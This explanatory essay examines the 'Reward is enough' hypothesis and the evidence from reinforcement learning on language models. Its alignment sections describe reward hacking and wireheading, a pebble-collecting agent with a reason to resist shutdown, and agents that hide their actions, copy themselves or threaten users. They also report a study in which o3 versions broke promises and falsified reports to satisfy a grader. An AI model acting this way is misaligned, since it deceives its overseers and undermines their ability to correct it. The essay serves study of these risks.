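Suppose song quality runs from 0 to 1 and an hour of foraging earns a reward of 0.5. If the reward for an hour of practice equals the song's quality, a beginner that sings at 0.1 gets 0.1 for practicing, so it forages instead. Rewarding improvement doesn't help a slow learner, which might improve by only 0.01 in an hour. If the reward is 1 minus the song's quality, the beginner gets 0.9 and keeps practicing, but it earns more by singing badly.

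The solution is to use two reward signals. The brain area that controls the notes gets more reward for better singing, and the area that allocates time gets more reward for practicing when the song is bad. Byrnes says this solution evolved, citing Fee and Goldberg (2011).

A single reward could cover both decisions in principle. If the bird's only reward were finding a mate next spring, it would have reason both to practice now and to sing well. But that reward comes once, months after thousands of practice notes, so the bird could hardly learn from it. The example therefore shows that a real learner may need several signals, but not that the best behavior serves several goals. Silver and colleagues partly allow for this in a footnote, where they note that an agent's internal reward may differ from the design goal it serves.

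Byrnes's second example is a man called Ned, who goes camping in the outback, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. In this example, Ned's whole brain follows one rule: after something bad happens, change every connection in whatever way makes it less likely to happen again. Ned becomes less keen on camping there, which is sensible. But he also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system becomes less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

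This is wishful thinking, and Byrnes concludes that perception needs a training signal that doesn't depend on whether what is perceived is good or bad. Prediction provides one, because a brain that expects no spider and then sees one has made an error whether or not it likes spiders. As with the birdsong, a perfect reward maximizer would still behave well. It would see spiders clearly, because failing to see them would reduce Ned's reward in the long run. The difficulty is in getting there by training every part of the brain on reward.

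Silver and colleagues can accept most of this, since their paper already allows for prediction and for what evolution builds into a newborn brain. Byrnes anticipates the reply that a system with all these parts is still doing reinforcement learning, just a more sophisticated kind. He doesn't dispute this, but says he didn't get that impression from the paper or its title.

If prediction, separate signals and inherited circuits can all count as ways of maximizing reward, the hypothesis excludes much less than it seems to. It still excludes abilities that burden an agent and never help it gain reward. Its strongest form, which the paper introduces with "taken to its limit", covers all intelligence, so it also excludes intelligence that serves no reward. Language models are a good test of this form.

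### What language models learn without reward

Language models have gained most of their abilities from pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. Before any reinforcement learning, a pretrained model can already write grammatical prose, translate and solve some mathematics problems.

A defender could call each correct prediction a reward, but a reward for predicting language looks like one chosen to produce a particular ability, and "Reward is enough" sets such rewards aside. A more plausible defense is that the people who wrote the training text had goals of their own, and that the model picked up abilities people had developed in pursuing them. The model still acquired these abilities without acting in an environment or maximizing any reward it received there.

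This counts against the hypothesis in its strongest form but not against the title's claim, since language could be learned from either prediction or reward. Testing that claim would mean seeing how far an agent gets on reward without the human text.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is partial evidence against this objection. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked solutions. The model earned reward mainly for correct final answers, which a program could check. Its score on AIME 2024, a difficult American high-school mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps, although neither habit earned reward. This fits the 2021 paper's claim that abilities can appear as by-products of maximizing reward, except that the model's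 pretraining data already contained a great deal of human reasoning.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether models like this gain new abilities or just use old ones more reliably. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each try, then

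$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of a correct answer somewhere in 256 attempts.

The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models (the pretrained models they started from) with one attempt, but the base models did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems at 128 attempts than the version trained with reinforcement learning. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised the one-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the score at 256 attempts.

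A model can reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions from a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

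They concluded that reinforcement learning was drawing out abilities which the base model already had. This looks a lot like Roitblat's claim that reward only selects. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain how it can happen. A common training method samples a group of answers to each problem, gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and calculates an advantage:

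$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers is right, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

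Cai and colleagues overcame this with limited help from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of what the model could solve, trained it on worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Moving the boundary here therefore required examples as well as reward.

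Other work finds that reward alone can extend what a model can solve. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems become solvable during ordinary training, but the total doesn't show this because too much training on easier problems makes others unsolvable. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. A model can fail eight times on a problem that is still within its reach. If it succeeds 1% of the time, it will fail eight times in a row about 92% of the time, and it can still learn from a later success.

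The kind of reward matters too. Suppose a solution takes 30 choices between two options, and only a complete solution earns reward. Blind guessing would succeed about once in a billion attempts. If each correct choice earns reward, the agent can learn the choices one at a time. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves more generally that when only complete solutions earn reward, improving much on the base model may take exponentially many checks of the reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that with frequent and accurate enough reward, models learned behaviors that the base model had almost no chance of producing. Roitblat's claim is therefore too strong, although someone usually has to design such a reward.

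Controlled experiments suggest that the two sides were often studying different situations. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains, measured at 128 attempts, only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were neither too easy nor too hard. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small models on artificial tasks that combine simple steps. Some models could do every step reliably but failed to learn the combinations, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After they were given a modest number of worked examples, reinforcement learning improved them substantially.

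This evidence bears on the 2021 conjecture about what RL agents will learn in practice. It suggests that the starting point matters a great deal, which challenges the expectation that reward will do nearly everything. It is only weak evidence about the hypothesis itself, because earning the maximum reward on a mathematics exam requires the missing solutions whether or not training ever finds them. Yue and colleagues also tested fairly small models that answered one question at a time, and they suggested that more training and longer interaction with an environment might give different results.

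### Learning from reward in context, and learning without it

Language models can also learn from reward without changes to their parameters. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough: LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners*, showed a model its earlier answers with a numerical reward beside each and asked it to try again. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. The model, GPT-4.1, scored its own steps from 0 to 3 and was never told whether an answer was correct.

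The model solved 90% of the problems within 50 attempts each. Taking the best of many independent answers solved 49%, even though that method used the true result to choose among them. Performance fell without the rewards, so the model wasn't just benefiting from more tries.

The title echoes the 2021 paper, but the result only partly supports that paper's hypothesis. The model improved by using reward, as an RL agent should, but it had acquired the ability to do so before the experiment began, largely from pretraining on text. Silver and colleagues expect the pursuit of reward to produce prediction, whereas here prediction seems to have come first and helped produce a learner that can use reward.

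Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, removed reward from the first stage of training. They took the idea from rat experiments by Hugh Blodgett and Edward Tolman, beginning in the 1920s. The rats wandered through a maze without food, and when the experimenters added food, the rats' performance improved abruptly. The rats had apparently learned the layout without a reward.

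In the language model version, the model answered questions and then trained on its own answers. Every answer got the same advantage of 1, whether it was right or wrong. The average score of one Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 9.4% to 22.3% on six mathematics tests. When Xiong and colleagues then introduced reward, its score reached 41.3%, compared with 40.6% for a model trained with reward throughout. Across six models, exploring first led to scores 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points higher than using reward throughout.

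Those final differences are small, and the comparison uses each model's best average score, which makes luck more of a problem. The early gains are larger, but they may partly come from answering more consistently, since the models had already learned mathematics in pretraining. The rats are better evidence that reward needn't drive all learning within a lifetime. But Sutton told AIhub that our rewards probably include understanding the world for its own sake, in which case the rats did get a reward for exploring. This may be true, but without independent evidence it repeats Skinner's mistake.

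### Starting from experience

In a position paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Han and colleagues go further and argue for using reward in pretraining itself, so that a model learns to reason by trial and error from the start instead of first learning the patterns in human text. This is more a proposal than a result, but carrying it out would test the conjecture much more directly than adding reward to a pretrained language model.

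Silver and Sutton, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, are now pursuing learning from experience in ventures that date from 2026, Silver with his company Ineffable Intelligence and Sutton with Oak Lab. The ventures show that both still take the idea seriously, but they aren't evidence that it works. Strong evidence for the conjecture would be an agent that learns language, or a similarly broad range of skills, mainly by acting and receiving reward, with little human text to start from.

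## What the hypothesis implies for alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. If almost any reward can produce general intelligence, nobody can infer from an agent's intelligence that its aims are good. A machine could negotiate with governments and invent new technology just to collect more pebbles.

### From pebbles to paperclips

Silver and colleagues meant the pebble collector as an encouraging example. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues call it "strikingly similar" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. The pebble collector seems friendlier mainly because the example ends earlier. It persuades people because doing so brings in pebbles, and it would have no reason to keep persuading them if force brought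 in more.

It would also have a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose it collects 100 pebbles a day and discounts the future by a factor of 0.9999 per day. If it runs forever, its cumulative reward is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.9999^t \times 100 = \frac{100}{1-0.9999} = 1{,}000{,}000$$

The first year contributes only about 36,000 of that. If the agent's owners plan to switch it off after a year, stopping them is worth about 27 times as much as all the pebbles it would collect before then. The agent isn't rewarded for survival itself, but it acquires a reason to survive, just as the squirrel acquires a reason to remember where its nuts are.

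This reasoning applies to an agent that plans years ahead and comes close to maximizing its reward. A weak agent would just pick up pebbles on the beach. Under the hypothesis, a reward for something good should also produce intelligence just as well. But safety then depends heavily on the choice of reward, and Vamplew and colleagues complain that the 2021 paper calls for building such agents without suggesting a safe reward.

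They also give a more ordinary example, in which software agents trade home-generated electricity for their owners. An agent could earn more by submitting bluff bids and manipulating the market. "Reward is enough" (2021) counted a squirrel's bluffing about its caches as social intelligence, but few people would want software that trades for them to bluff.

### Separate objectives for safety

Vamplew and colleagues want designers to make safety and ethics separate components of a vector reward. The system would work out many policies in advance, each suited to a different weighting of the objectives. A human overseer would choose one, review the results, and switch policies or add an objective if needed. After an accident, the system could report which trade-off it had made, whereas an agent with a scalar reward could report only that its action had the highest expected reward.

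The system should also defer to people when a trade-off is unfamiliar. Suppose a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The control system recognizes that it is an animal, but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost production. It should ask a responsible person what to do, or shut down safely if it can't reach anyone. If the parrot is about to fly into the production line, the system has to act immediately and report its decision afterwards.

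A vector reward would help with some mistakes, but its list of objectives can be misspecified too. If the factory measures animal safety by counting injured animals on camera, the system can get a perfect score by keeping the parrot out of view. If nobody thought to list animal safety, the system may not detect any trade-off. Deferring to people doesn't require a vector reward, since a designer could make an agent with a scalar reward ask for help whenever it is unsure what people would want.

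Separate objectives make trade-offs easier to inspect and correct, but they don't ensure that the rewards measure the right things. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow, but they still think oversight is worth attempting.

### Wrong rewards and wrong lessons

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designer didn't intend. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives the example of a boat in the video game Coast Runners that scored points by spinning in circles while on fire, when its designers wanted it to follow the race course. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that people also use the term for a model that cheats on a user's task, which can happen without any faulty reward in training.

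Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that learned to run to the right instead. The coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level, so both aims earned the same reward.

Byrnes explains why the problem may get worse as agents become more inventive. An agent that plans ahead estimates how good its plans are with a value function learned from past rewards. These estimates are least reliable for truly new plans. The reward corrects an estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or rewritten its own reward.

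He illustrates the gap between reward and value with addictive drugs. Many people refuse a drug because they know they would find it rewarding and don't want to become addicted. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, and so edit their own reward to match their values. People usually admire this, but a programmer might not admire an AI that edited the reward the programmer had carefully written.

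### Does a trained agent want reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to take control of its reward. They consider an idealized agent that has to learn what its goal is. Suppose people send it a large reward whenever they like the state of the world. The agent can explain this in two ways: its goal is that state of the world (call this $W$), or its goal is the sending of the signal ($S$). After it has seen data $D$, the odds between these hypotheses are

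$$\frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(W \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(D \mid W)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(W)}$$

Both hypotheses predict the same rewards during training, so the middle fraction equals 1 and the odds never change. However long it trains, the agent can't rule out $S$, so it has an incentive to interfere with the signal, a behavior researchers call wireheading. Cohen and his co-authors concluded in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced RL agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Presumably the danger is that the agent would act against people to stop them from taking the signal back.

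Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, takes the opposite view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward, and he doesn't expect RL to produce one in general. His argument is about what reward does during training. In the simplest algorithms of the kind he discusses, the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, receives total reward $R$, and the algorithm changes the agent's parameters $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

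$$R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of change in the parameters $\theta$ that raises it fastest. Reward is only a multiplier that determines how much more likely the action becomes, and the agent doesn't need to think about reward.

Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Training strengthens the processes that were active in the robot at the time, which were mostly those for recognizing trash and picking it up. Later the robot works out what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, training would turn it into a robot that presses the button instead of clearing trash, so a robot that cares about clearing trash has a reason not to press it.

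Cohen and colleagues might reply that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but few people have that as their main aim.

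The two sides partly describe different agents. Cohen and colleagues start with an agent that explicitly reasons about what its goal might be, while Turner starts with a network whose aims develop from habits that earned reward. Turner acknowledges that some people care about reward for its own sake, and that he hadn't analyzed RL that starts from a pretrained language model.

The 2021 hypothesis doesn't settle the dispute over what an agent wants, because its abilities can serve the maximization of reward whatever it wants. An agent rewarded with +1 for each pebble it collects might want the pebbles or the +1, and either aim would give it a reason to use vehicles and understand tides. The two aims would lead to different behavior only if the agent could get the +1 without collecting a pebble. "Reward is enough" treats the source of the reward as part of the environment, so a perfect reward-maximizer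 would then take the reward directly if doing so earned it more. An agent that kept collecting pebbles instead would be intelligent but would no longer be maximizing reward.

An agent that doesn't want reward could still be dangerous. Turner quotes his collaborator Quintin Pope as saying that the trash robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values.

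### Evidence from language models

Rewarding a model for cheating can lead to misaligned behavior in situations unlike those in training. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found this in 2025 when they studied such cheating, known as reward hacking, in the company's production reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues report that telling the model during training that the cheat is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, partly prevents the misaligned behavior.

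Late in 2025 Turner argued that such hacking doesn't show that models have reward as a goal. A model that hardcodes the expected test answers instead of solving the problem has found an unintended way to pass, without pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. Even when a model writes "to get high reward, I should do X", "reward" may just mean doing well. But Turner also withdrew an earlier argument, which assumed that an agent would develop other aims before it learned what reward was. Language models learn about reward from text before RL begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start.

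Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models do what they believe will earn reward from the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in an RL run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who demand honesty. For the other copy, they swapped these preferences. A model that cares only about what the leaders want should follow them in both cases.

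In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Saved version | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

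A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, had similar results. The researchers also tested harmless coding preferences, such as two equivalent ways of building a list. On average, the models increasingly sided with the grader during training, while their choices in conflicts between users, company leaders and an invented European law changed little. In a separate experiment, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward-hack shifted its coding style towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points for the reward-hacking version and 2 for the original.

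This is good evidence that RL can make a model more responsive to its grader, though it comes from a single RL run and mostly short coding tasks. It doesn't show that the models meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because a model that breaks its promise also finishes the task, and the test includes no case where a model could get reward without finishing it. One example, which the researchers picked by hand, comes closer. A late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and gave an even number. The researchers' measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim.

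The results already create a problem for safety testing, because a model that is honest when it expects a grader to reward honesty will do well on honesty tests. Højmark and colleagues also cite a June 2026 evaluation by the testing group METR, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

### A reward that users can correct

Silver and Sutton acknowledge in their 2025 essay that it seems users couldn't direct an agent with one fixed reward signal towards whatever they want. They propose making the reward adjustable. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and output the reward as a single number. If the user's request is "improve my fitness", the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user later seems dissatisfied, the network would change how it combines them.

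The scheme has two levels. Let $r_w$ be the reward with adjustable settings $w$, and let $U$ be the user's satisfaction:

$$\max_w \; U(\pi_w), \qquad \text{where } \pi_w \text{ maximizes } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_w(t)\Big]$$

The agent does the inner part by itself, learning a policy $\pi_w$ from plentiful measurements. User feedback drives the outer part, so a little human data can guide a lot of learning. Silver and Sutton prefer this to having experts judge each action in advance, since an expert may not recognize a strategy better than their own. For example, the person who eats a cake is a better source of reward than an expert who has only read the recipe.

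According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Silver and Sutton accept that such agents may be harder to control, but suggest that agents in constant contact with the world could notice unintended consequences and adjust. They also expect slow real-world processes, such as medical trials, to slow AI development. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver applied the idea to the paperclip maximizer. He said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice that the growing number of paperclips was distressing people, and would change what it was optimizing. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

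### What could go wrong with "improve my fitness"

Byrnes replies that a capable agent could exploit every part of this reward. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the agent could attach it to a paint shaker. At three shakes a second, the tracker would record 259,200 steps a day, compared with perhaps 8,000 for an active person. The agent could also drug the user to increase sleep, force the user to exercise forever, and prevent anyone from switching it off.

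User feedback should correct the paint shaker problem, because the user can complain and the reward will change. Byrnes agrees that training an agent, finding a problem and fixing it works today. He expects this cycle to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, by hiding its actions or copying itself elsewhere. The feedback is also only a measurement of the user's satisfaction, so the agent could improve it by threatening the user into pressing "satisfied", or by altering the user so that they no longer show distress.

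Adjusting the reward doesn't help if every available setting is dangerous. Byrnes imagines a system that can weigh 100 signals and calls the result "a 100-dimensional snake pit". His examples don't prove that every setting is dangerous, since they don't cover every combination. He also assumes an agent that pursues its reward very effectively over a long period. Designers could reward only the next hour's results, which would remove much of the incentive to seize control. Byrnes replies that this would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

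One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that developers will have to solve reward hacking anyway, because an agent that fakes its results isn't very useful. Byrnes replied that a person could hold a reward button and press it only after confirming that the work was real, for instance by checking that the money had arrived in the bank. That would produce useful, profitable agents until one became able to take the button. The same method wouldn't produce reliable alignment research, because people can't easily check whether an argument about alignment is right.

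Byrnes is less worried about today's language models, which inherit much of their decency from human text. An agent that learns mainly from its own experience wouldn't inherit it, and might understand what people feel, as a hunter understands an animal, without caring about them. People care partly because evolution built social drives into their rewards, and nobody yet knows how to write those drives into a program. This concern applies directly to Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia, Huang and Lin write that the company plans a "superlearner" with no pretraining.

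Sutton objected to such fears in a talk, saying that people feel threatened by AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes answers that Silver and Sutton, in their essay, reason about the algorithms of future agents to predict what those agents will be able to do, and that the same method works for predicting what goals they will have. That seems fair, although his own predictions could still be wrong. He thinks a safe reward probably exists, but that nobody has found one.

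### A separate reward for honesty

In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes had made the more constructive suggestion of training different parts of an AI on different rewards. Suppose an AI is trying to invent a better solar panel, and one part designs panels while another chooses what to tell its developers. If the same reward trains both parts, the AI may learn to say whatever gets the panel built, even if it misleads the developers. Byrnes would train the speaking part on a separate reward, unrelated to solar panels, for clear and honest communication. Like his songbird, the AI would then have two reward signals.

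Vamplew and colleagues propose a single decision-maker that weighs its objectives against each other. In Byrnes's example, the part that speaks gets no reward for a better panel, so it never has to weigh honesty against one. In the promise-breaking test, by contrast, the same model made the promise and had to finish the task.

Someone still has to judge what counts as honest, and the speaking part could learn to satisfy that judge instead of telling the truth. Byrnes also warns that parts with different rewards might try to trick or hack each other. He thinks the risky period comes when the planning part is clever enough to undermine the others but doesn't yet have good aims of its own, and he would try to make it as short as possible.
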